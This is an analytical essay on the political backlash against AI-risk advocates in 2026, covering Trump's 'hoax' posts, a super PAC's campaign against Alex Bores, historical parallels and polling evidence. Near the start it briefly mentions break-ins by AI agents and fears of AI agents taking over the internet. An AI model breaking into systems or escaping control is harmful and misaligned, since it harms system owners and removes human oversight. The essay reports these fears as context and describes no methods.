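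Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggested that the salience of AI, or how much the public has it in mind, rose more in a week than in the previous year. Coxon wasn't solely responsible for the rise. The summer's break-ins by AI agents had already caused alarm, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing down AI four days after the resignation. The rise also doesn't show that the public agreed with Coxon, since people who thought Coxon was a crank would also have had AI on their minds.

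### The backlash and the "Hoax Buster"

Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", timed for the elections and the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the companies (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the charge in more detail in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), writing that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the laboratories and had picked his moment with the help of a network of effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety.

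Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. If Goertzel's other claims were right, the popular story of a programmer's sudden change of heart was misleading. But people who plan their publicity can still be telling the truth, and the argument about competitive pressure doesn't depend on when Coxon first believed it.

Some hostile reactions did not depend on a theory of a plot. The statements themselves put off the commentator Andrew Sharp (2026), who wrote in *Some of All Fears* that "some people are just crazy" and that the public should treat the leading AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He quoted his targets fairly, including Hubinger's 10% and a long sentence from Amodei about swarms of AI agents taking over the internet. He then listed earlier alarms, such as the belief of Amodei and others at OpenAI in 2019 that the model GPT-2 was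 too dangerous to release. He also gave reasons why particular disasters would be hard to cause, for instance that banks keep backups disconnected from any network and that launching a nuclear weapon takes several people.

President Trump joined in with three posts on Monday 14 September. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote, describing the hoax as the belief that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026)). Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes another post, in which he called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax. According to Basu, he also blamed Democrats for the panic, called it part of a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he phoned the All-In Summit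 in Los Angeles during an interview with Nvidia's chief executive and told thousands of executives and investors over a speakerphone that the robots would not take over.

The line about marching robots is a false paraphrase, since Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing of the kind. Trump's denial that AI could take over contradicts something the researchers do believe, and he is entitled to disagree with them. But he had no evidence for the word "hoax", which implies that they know the claim is untrue. Coxon has said that insiders express more fear in private than in public, whereas people running a hoax would do the opposite.

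Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". This is probably the clearest official use of the charge. The message attacks a movement that most voters have never heard of and quotes none of its members.

The campaign probably didn't persuade Trump of anything. Basu points out that Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start for his own reasons, including the race with China and a booming stock market. His allies in Silicon Valley mostly gave him a story about who was to blame.

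### What the administration has said since

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage the technology rather than restrict it (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. On 9 October Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, reported that Trump had called people who still used the term the enemy, though the order binds only federal agencies. On 6 November Trump said that he fully supported the development of superintelligence, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта"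 в США*.

The new name could cause trouble for advocates, whether or not anyone intended that. They use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, and several want to ban it. If the government applies the word to every chatbot, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound to many people like a proposal to ban AI.

But the administration did not act as if all the warnings were a hoax. On the day of the renaming order, Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). By mid-October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had met for the first time. According to Hashim and Irwin, it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and asked an official to set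 up incident reporting. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about whether people can keep control of their models. A self-policing accord is far weaker than a law, and the report may lead to no action, but a president who really thought the subject was a fraud would have little reason to study it.

### Johnston's count of the attacks

Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He used AI tools and keyword searches to gather more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some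 time, and each became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

The accounts that posted most included Leading the Future, Alliance for the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the All-In podcast and Innovation Council Action, another political group close to the industry. Johnston concluded that people tied to the industry and the administration had generated or amplified much of the backlash. He acknowledged that many commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who dismisses the fears as industry hype.

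The study is good evidence that these organisations took part, since anyone can look up their posts, but much weaker evidence of how large their share was. Johnston searched for phrases he already associated with the attacks and chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he could easily have missed an unconnected person who mocked Coxon in other words. He looked mainly at one platform, which is popular with investors and journalists, so his findings are weak evidence of what most voters saw. He also had an interest in the result, as a campaigner for the other side.

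The timing does not prove coordination either. A resignation that tens of millions of people read about will set off a burst of hostile posts even if the people posting have never spoken to one another. To show a coordinated campaign, Johnston would need something like shared drafts, payments or instructions. Goertzel's theory about Coxon has the same weakness, because people who know one another and share a belief will often speak up at the same time. Johnston partly concedes that the two sides are alike, granting that well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and arguing that the accusation of running a psyop fits the accusers just as well.

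In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) answered the related charge that AI companies issue warnings to sell their products or gain protection from competitors. He argued that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that outside experts are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. This is strong evidence against a corporate plot, but weaker evidence against Sacks's charge, which blames philanthropists and activists, because years of their campaigning could have influenced academics too. Still, it is inaccurate to call a concern "fringe" if over half the researchers in such a survey take it seriously.

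### The race in Manhattan

The best-documented attempt to punish a politician for regulating AI was Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores. Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, and in 2026 he ran for the open congressional seat in New York's 12th district. In The Nation (2026), he recalled being told by phone the previous November that he was the group's top target. Three weeks later, the group pledged at least $10 million against him. He said its founders wanted to "make an example" of him so that no other politician would try to regulate AI.

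Bores had expected the attacks to have little to do with AI policy (*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026)), and the one that caused the biggest row was indeed about his former job at Palantir. In January Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent $326,000 on an advertisement claiming that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE, the federal immigration police. City & State (2026) reported that Bores called the advertisement false and defamatory and sent a letter demanding that Think Big withdraw it, but Think Big refused. The attack was odd for this group because the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of its backers.

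In that message, the operatives did not suggest that Bores was a doomer or that his allies wanted to bomb data centers. They had money for research and polling, and years of alarming quotations to choose from, but they evidently thought that linking him to ICE would hurt him more.

This does not show that the quotations are harmless. Democrats in Manhattan particularly dislike ICE, and consultants might choose differently in a Republican primary in Texas. A fund backed by AI investors also has a reason to avoid the subject of AI. Voters who saw an advertisement calling Bores an extremist on AI would have learned that he wanted to regulate it, and many of them would have liked that. His supporters said this was why the group kept quiet. The choice shows that the operatives did not expect to gain by talking about AI in this district, but it can't show how voters would have reacted to Yudkowsky's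 remarks about airstrikes.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent much to elect. Fortune (2026) reported that pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, some of it from a group that Anthropic backs, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Since his side had more than twice as much AI money, the attacks do not obviously explain his defeat. The support may even have hurt him. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat.

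The day before the vote, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that the campaign against Bores had backfired. Leading the Future had copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter, both of whom lost. Piper thought the method worked because few voters care about cryptocurrency, so a politician gains nothing by standing up to the industry. She argued that many Americans do care about AI, and more will as it spreads, so an attack from the AI industry can work as an endorsement.

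Her headline looked premature a day later, when Leading the Future's main target lost, but her reasoning has held up better. The group spent $8.2 million, about 29% of everything it had spent by October, to help defeat one supporter of regulation, and the winner, Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

### The midterms and the politicians

The general election in November was a poor test of the group's power. In the month before Hashim and Irwin wrote, most of its $4.65 million in new spending had gone to uncompetitive races that its candidates would probably have won anyway. Xavier Becerra supports new safety rules, but his election as governor of California isn't much of a test either, because people elect governors for many other reasons.

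Candidates' behaviour before the vote is more informative. Three weeks before the election, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. He made this drastic proposal after opponents had spent a month calling such ideas hysterical, so he must have thought it would win him votes, or at least not lose him many. Rival super PACs that favour safety rules were also raising and spending millions, which made candidates less afraid of ending up like Bores.

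Republicans have more to fear from a charge that the President repeats, but many opposed the AI industry before he made the charge. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill after members of both parties objected. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the ban would have undone a law her state had just passed to protect children. Woolf also quotes a leading figure in Trump's movement who called the AI industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Conservatives who oppose the industry for these reasons are unlikely to think they have joined the "woke left".

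Leading the Future itself seems to have adjusted. It recently spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

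## What happened when earlier advocates proposed drastic remedies for catastrophic threats?

Opponents have been quoting AI risk advocates for only a few years, too short a time to show how a drastic proposal affects a reputation or a cause over decades. Campaigns over nuclear weapons, population and climate change have longer records. In another case, from 2012, accusing opponents of extremism harmed the accusers themselves.

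### Russell's ultimatum to the Soviet Union

For four years after Hiroshima only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy everywhere under an international authority with its own inspectors. Other countries would have had to halt their weapons programmes and trust the United States to hand over its bombs later. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and would not accept intrusive inspections.

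The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. He had opposed the First World War and many people took him for a pacifist, though he had always considered a few wars justified. In October 1945, before the Baruch Plan existed, he proposed a confederation of states under American leadership. He wrote that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join after time for reflection, and that "A casus belli would not be difficult to find" (quoted in Blitz, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR*). In December 1947 he suggested that an alliance should tell Russia to accept its terms or face war, and said he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

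*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) sorts more than a dozen public statements that Russell made from 1945 to 1948 by whether they demanded war outright, demanded an ultimatum that he expected the Soviets to accept, or demanded an ultimatum that he expected them to reject. None of the statements demanded war outright, and until 1948 Russell usually said that the Soviets would probably yield.

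Russell went further in private. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, a letter to an American psychiatrist, Russell (1948) predicted that a Soviet invasion would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but he thought war would be worthwhile even so. He did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

How much his expectations matter depends on what he thought would happen without a threat. Suppose that war against a Soviet Union with atomic bombs would be ten times as destructive as war against one without them, and that an ultimatum would prevent the later war whether or not the Soviets gave in. On a crude count of lives, the ultimatum makes sense if its chance of starting a war is less than ten times the chance of war without it. An ultimatum with a 40% chance of starting a war is therefore a bad idea if the later war has a 3%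 chance of happening, but if the later war is certain, the ultimatum is worth issuing even if it is sure to start a war.

Russell did treat the later war as certain, telling the House of Lords in April 1947 that atomic war would come "inevitably" if individual nations developed their own bombs. He gave no argument for this claim, as *Russell in the Lords* points out, even though most of his case rested on it. Nearly 80 years later, the war has not happened. "Inevitably" was far too strong, though the absence of war doesn't prove the risk was small.

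### The misquotation and the denials

The Lords speech attracted almost no attention, and the Daily Telegraph paraphrased it in 29 words. The trouble began on 20 November 1948, when Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. In his talk he urged the West to strengthen its defences so that the Russians would see they could not win a war. Then somebody asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", there could be war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear.

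Reynolds News, a Sunday paper, quoted Russell as saying that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or "lie down and let them govern us". Blitz found no such sentence in the typescript or the published text. The Communist Daily Worker ran the headline "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". These reports left out his condition and the outcome he preferred, in which Western strength would make war unnecessary. But a listener could easily have come away with the same impression. Earlier that year Russell had published a ranking of possible futures in which "a war soon, ending in an American victory" came second, after an agreement to divide the world.

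Russell denied within days that he had urged immediate war. In 1951, after a New Statesman columnist wrote that he had favoured dropping bombs on Moscow, he replied that he had once hoped the Russians "might be induced by threats" to accept the Baruch Plan. His reply was fairly accurate. In 1953, however, he told the American magazine The Nation that the story of his supporting a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". The next year Marseille published the letter. When the BBC's John Freeman asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it, since "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He later explained that he had forgotten ever holding the view.

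His biographer Ronald Clark concluded that Russell had been trying to hide his past. Perkins thinks the early denials were correct, because Russell was denying only that he had called for war outright, but suspects that he later obscured the record to distract from the Marseille letter. Blitz blames Russell's exasperation at being asked the same question for years. Bone, in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*, gives Perkins's distinction less weight and suggests that the logical distance between threatening a strike and supporting one "was never a great one". Whoever is right, the word "invention" was a mistake, because it let critics accuse Russell of dishonesty as well as belligerence, and the charge of dishonesty was easier to support from his own words.

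### How opponents used it against a disarmament campaigner

At first, Russell's position lost him friends on the left but did him little other harm. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club condemned his statements by 28 votes to 8, and he gave up its honorary presidency. He received the Nobel Prize in Literature the following month. The British government had liked his firmness enough to send him to Berlin during the Soviet blockade to encourage the city to resist.

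Russell's earlier position hurt him more after he changed sides. He decided that no war between the great powers could be worth fighting once they had hydrogen bombs, and he helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Its marches eventually brought thousands of people onto Britain's streets, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*. In February 1959 he supported a motion in the Lords for Britain to offer to give up its bombs. Russell had explained his change of mind in the last chapter of his new book, and Lord Home, replying for the government, remarked that the chapter had the disarming title "Inconsistency" (Hansard, *Nuclear Disarmament*).

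In September 1961 Russell, aged 89, appeared in court for planning a mass sit-down protest. Time opened its report with a version of the sentence he had repudiated in 1948, printed as a quotation from him. It added that once Russia had the bomb, he had begun pleading with the West "to lie down before world Communism". This was wrong too, since in 1954, five years after the first Soviet test, Russell was still arguing against any slackening in Western rearmament, according to Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*.

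The story also reached individual supporters. In 1962 a schoolboy who had refused to join his school's cadet corps, partly because of Russell's writings, told Russell that a naval commander had advised him not to believe anything Russell said, since Russell had once advocated war with Russia. A few weeks after Russell's death, The Spectator (1970) set out his reversals as a reason to distrust the case for disarmament. In 2001 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who had been in Russell's audience at Westminster School, wrote to The Economist that Russell had advocated a nuclear strike, leaving out Russell's condition as the newspapers had in 1948.

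None of this seems to have done the campaign much harm. Opponents had strong arguments that did not depend on Russell's past, and Home spent only a sentence or two on Russell's inconsistency and most of his speech on Soviet divisions, submarines and the needs of Britain's allies. People who feared the bomb could support disarmament whether or not Russell had been consistent. The following year the Labour Party's conference voted for unilateral disarmament, though it reversed itself in 1961.

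### Ehrlich's famines

Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. An early review, Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969), quotes the book's opening, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", and its forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes begun to prevent it. The book sold more than two million copies, and The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's "Tonight Show" more than 20 times.

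At the 2% annual growth of the late 1960s, the world's population would double in about 35 years, and Ehrlich did not believe that food production could keep up. The population did double, and is now above eight billion, but new varieties of wheat and rice made harvests grow faster. Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell, although Ehrlich had written, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase" in it.

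Ehrlich was prepared to accept compulsory birth control in the United States if voluntary methods failed, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb*. For India he recommended compulsory sterilisation, which he called "coercion in a good cause" (EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*). He also discussed adding sterilising drugs to the water supply, but said that no suitable drug existed and turned instead to taxes on large families. Critics are therefore right that he supported forced sterilisation, but those who say he planned to drug the water are exaggerating.

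In the mid-1970s India's government, ruling under emergency powers, sterilised millions of people, many of them under duress. Indian officials had set sterilisation targets before the book appeared, so Ehrlich can't have been the main cause. But the campaign showed what his phrase could mean in practice. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, governments and family-planning organisations formally rejected coercion.

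In the best-known example, the economist Julian Simon used Ehrlich's confidence against him. Simon argued that shortages raise prices, which lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, so raw materials become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the price of the metals fell by almost 58%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

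The bet was a poor test of the book because metal prices are weak evidence about famine. Simon was also lucky with the timing, since economists who later reran the bet found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. But a lost bet is easy to understand, and opponents have cited this one ever since as a reason to ignore environmental forecasts in general.

Opponents have continued to use Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* against him. After CBS interviewed him about extinctions in 2023, The Spectator Australia called him a "hack Nostradamus" and brought up the famines he had predicted for the 1970s and his "inhuman solutions". This criticized Ehrlich without addressing his claim about extinctions, which didn't depend on his famine forecasts. His record is a reason to discount his confidence, but it is much weaker evidence against other scientists, who made different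 forecasts by different methods.

Association with Ehrlich did not always block a political appointment. John Holdren had joined Ehrlich's side of the bet, and in 2009, when he was Barack Obama's nominee for science adviser, a Republican senator questioned him about the alarming forecasts of earlier decades. The Senate confirmed him without opposition. In a retrospective that the Environment & Society Portal quotes, the Ehrlichs concede that the book had flaws but say it introduced millions of people to the idea that the Earth's capacity is finite.

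### The Green New Deal's fact sheet

On 7 February 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal, a non-binding resolution for a ten-year national effort to cut greenhouse gas emissions and create jobs. In an accompanying fact sheet, Ocasio-Cortez's office explained that the goal was net-zero rather than zero emissions because the drafters weren't sure they could "fully get rid of farting cows and airplanes that fast". The fact sheet also called for enough high-speed rail to make air travel unnecessary, and promised economic security to people "unwilling to work".

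The resolution contained none of these lines. Her staff took the fact sheet off her website within about a day, and her chief of staff said they had posted an unfinished draft by mistake. By then opponents had copies. President Trump congratulated the Democrats on a plan to "permanently eliminate" planes, cars and cows. This reversed the fact sheet's point, since the drafters were explaining why cows and planes would still be there in ten years, although the words "that fast" suggested that they would have liked to go further.

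The Republican majority leader then forced a vote in the Senate, hoping to make Democrats defend the plan or abandon it. On 26 March, 57 senators voted against taking it up and none voted in favor. Three Democrats and an independent allied with them were among the 57. The other 43 members of the Democratic caucus voted "present" to protest the lack of hearings.

Republican support for the Green New Deal fell sharply in the same months. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) treated the plan's sudden fame as a "natural field experiment" and compared national surveys of about 1,000 registered voters each from December 2018 and April 2019. In December, 64% of Republicans supported the plan after reading a short description, and 82% of all those surveyed had never heard its name, as Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like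 the Green New Deal* reported. By April, Republican support had fallen to 44%, while Democrats' support stayed high. With perhaps 400 Republicans in each survey, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about seven points, so it is very unlikely to explain the 20-point drop.

Courthouse News reported that Republicans who had heard more about the plan liked it less, as did those who watched more Fox News, which covered it heavily. Fox's coverage may not explain all of this dislike, because people who already dislike climate policy are more likely to choose Fox.

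The study can't show how much the fact sheet contributed. The description people read in December did not mention that Democrats were behind the plan. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) predicted on 9 January, a month before the fact sheet, that Republican support would fall once voters found out, and noted that Fox News and the New York Post were already attacking the plan. Cost is another possible explanation, since opponents were circulating an estimate of up to $93 trillion. Benegal and Green's *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal* reports a survey experiment that varied both the cost and the party behind a proposal, which two national surveys cannot do. The social scientist K. McConnell, writing about rural voters, described the evidence that the plan's name had become a partisan signal as preliminary and observational.

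My reading of the sequence is a guess, but the party label probably accounted for most of the attack's effect, and the cows made it more memorable.

By autumn, Democrats and Republicans largely disagreed about what the Green New Deal was for. The Bucknell Institute for Public Policy's *A Timeline of Public Opinion on the Green New Deal* (2019) reports a survey in which 65% of Democrats said that "it is necessary to combat climate change" described the plan very well, while 55% of Republicans said it did not describe the plan well at all.

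Ocasio-Cortez kept her seat easily. Joe Biden said in a 2020 debate that he did not support the Green New Deal, and he won the election. In 2022 he signed the largest climate spending law in American history, which passed without a single Republican vote. Trump still called that law the Green New Deal. On his first day back in office in 2025, he signed an order that paused its funding under the heading "Terminating the Green New Deal".

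### Heartland's billboard

The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, had spent years disputing mainstream climate science. In May 2012, it advertised a conference on a digital billboard beside a Chicago motorway. The billboard showed a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland planned to feature Charles Manson and Fidel Castro next. In a press release, it said that the most prominent advocates of global warming were not scientists but "murderers, tyrants, and madmen".

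That sentence was false. Even if Kaczynski had cared only about the climate, the argument would have been worthless, because a murderer can hold a correct belief. Heartland took the billboard down after about a day. Its president, Joseph Bast, called it an experiment and refused to apologise.

Heartland's allies reacted fastest. Speakers pulled out of the conference, and a Republican congressman threatened to do the same. The insurer State Farm, the drinks company Diageo and several other companies ended their support. Most of Heartland's insurance staff left and founded a separate think tank, R Street. Forecast the Facts, a campaign group that was urging companies to drop Heartland, estimated after about two weeks that Heartland had lost $825,000, more than a third of what it had hoped to raise from companies that year.

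The billboard was only one cause of the losses. In February a climate scientist had obtained Heartland's donor list by deception and leaked it, and General Motors withdrew in March, before the billboard went up. The companies exposed by the leak were already under pressure, and the billboard gave them a reason to leave that nobody could call political. Heartland survived, and its staff had allies in the first Trump administration.

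### Why the damage differed

Ehrlich's forecast did him lasting harm partly because it was unconditional. He had written that no programme begun in 1968 could prevent the famines, so he could not plausibly credit the plant breeders with having averted them. Russell also made a dated forecast, but he gave odds and said that action could change them. In the 1959 debate he said that "unless something rather drastic is done" it was at least as likely as not that no Britons would be alive by the end of the century. Millions were still alive then, but opponents have made far less of this than of his ultimatum.

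It also mattered who had spoken. Russell held no office in 1948, and the disarmament campaign did not exist until ten years later, so opponents could use his words to embarrass him but not to describe what the campaign wanted. The Green New Deal's fact sheet came from its sponsor's office on the day the resolution was launched, so opponents could reasonably present it as an explanation of the resolution, and withdrawing it looked more like a retreat than a correction. Heartland was even less able to distance itself from its billboard, because the billboard was an official advertisement and every company on Heartland's donor list was funding the organisation that ran it.

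Disowning a proposal seems to have protected the people who disowned it better than it protected their policies. Biden rejected the Green New Deal and won, but opponents still called his climate law by that name. R Street's founders escaped association with Heartland's billboard by leaving the organisation. The family-planning movement renounced coercion only after governments had forcibly sterilised people, too late to stop critics from associating the movement with Ehrlich.

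These comparisons are loose because the four cases also differ in decade, country and the strength of the underlying argument. Researchers have held such factors constant in experiments on climate protest, but those experiments covered days or weeks, while opponents have been quoting Ehrlich for half a century.

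## Did provocative statements measurably raise opposition?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read Yudkowsky's airstrike passage, or any comparable statement about AI, and then gave their opinion of a moderate AI law. The evidence is indirect and comes from polls of Americans about AI dating from before 2023, psychology experiments on other movements' radicals, and a few studies of milder warnings about AI. None of it suggests that provocative statements turned many ordinary people against regulation. There is less evidence about politicians and engineers, and lobbying records show who spent money but not why.

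### Public opinion since 2021

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. If provocative statements had discredited worries about AI, the share of people who were more concerned should have fallen afterward.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Published since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
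| December 2022 | 38% | None of the statements discussed here |
| August 2023 | 52% | The pause letter, Yudkowsky's Time article, the statement on extinction |
| August 2024 | 51% | The Center for AI Policy's first bill |
| June 2025 | 50% | "Superintelligence Strategy", the Center's second bill |

Concern rose by 14 points in the period that included the Time article, then barely changed for two years. The later one-point declines are small enough to be due to chance.

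In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in the spring of 2023 to 31% a year later. But the first survey took place some weeks after the Time article, so the 40% would already include any immediate reaction to it. Millions of people also got used to chatbots during that year, which is probably a better explanation for the fall.

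People can worry about AI without wanting a law or a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and reports that about 60% supported the six-month pause. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Two years later, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Large majorities supported slowing or regulating AI, but the questions differ too much to form a trend. The six-month pause was first proposed in March 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 60%.

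*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a survey report by Rethink Priorities, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of that group mentioned, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. People don't always know why they hold their opinions, but if disgust with the movement's radicals had been a major cause of disagreement, it should have been among the most common reasons.

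AI had also not split the parties the way the Green New Deal did in early 2019, when Republican support for it fell by 20 points in four months. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (March 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. President Trump called AI risk a hoax six months after they published, so a partisan split may have opened since then.

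### What a level line can hide

Nobody knows what these figures would have been if Yudkowsky had written nothing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 two weeks before the Time article. If the new products alone would have raised concern by 18 points and the article reduced it by four, Pew would have recorded the same 14-point rise, and its figures would not show the article's effect.

A statement's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people saw it. If 5% of adults came across the airstrike passage, and support for regulation dropped by ten points among them, national support would fall by half a point, well within the margin of error of about three points for a poll of 1,000 people. The damage could still be serious if that 5% included most of the people who work on technology policy.

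It seems likely that few people were paying attention to the advocates' warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The paper treats this as a failure of the advocates' message, which it is, but if the public hardly noticed the warnings, they can't have caused much offense.

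Polls that measure concern about AI may also miss a drop in support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation. An opponent who convinced voters that only fanatics distrust the companies might therefore weaken support for a law without making anyone less worried about AI. The study also found a strong correlation between support for slowing AI down and support for banning certain AI technologies. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many people who like the moderate policy aren't repelled by the drastic one.

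### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Experiments supply the missing comparison because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. The most relevant experimental paper on other movements, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), examines whether the radical flank effect is positive or negative, and whether it comes from the radicals' tactics or their agenda.

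In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group whose agenda and tactics varied between participants. The agenda was either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. The tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, pouring blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. Everybody then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it. The second experiment repeated this with 1,656 people and two climate groups. This time, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

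In two experiments, one group's radical tactics slightly increased support for a moderate group. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second, an effect of about 0.14 of a standard deviation in each. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. People identified more with the moderate group because its tactics looked less radical by contrast.

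A radical agenda made almost no difference to support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, average support for them was about 71.0 when the other group had a moderate agenda and 71.5 when it had a radical one. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the effect could be anything from a two-point loss to a three-point gain, so the data rule out a large effect but not a small one.

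A radical agenda greatly reduced support for the group that held it, though. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group averaged 2.53 when its agenda was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate, a difference twice as large as the drop caused by radical tactics.

A worldwide halt to large training runs is a radical agenda. Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal is also one, strictly speaking, because it concerns what governments should do, not what his followers should do. If the results carry over, demands like these would greatly reduce support for MIRI but would hardly lower or raise support for a moderate group that wants incident reporting. That would disappoint advocates who hope that an extreme demand will make a mild one look reasonable.

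Opponents who present the airstrike passage as a call for violence make an agenda sound like a tactic. Taken literally, the experiments imply that this misreading should slightly help moderate groups. But Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that a movement's radicals and moderates are one group. Andreessen and Haldar treated them as one group when they attributed Yudkowsky's proposal to the whole movement. The researchers also say that the experiments may favour a contrast between the groups because participants read clear descriptions of both, one straight after the other. Voters who have heard only of "doomers" cannot make that comparison.

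### Can words alone do harm?

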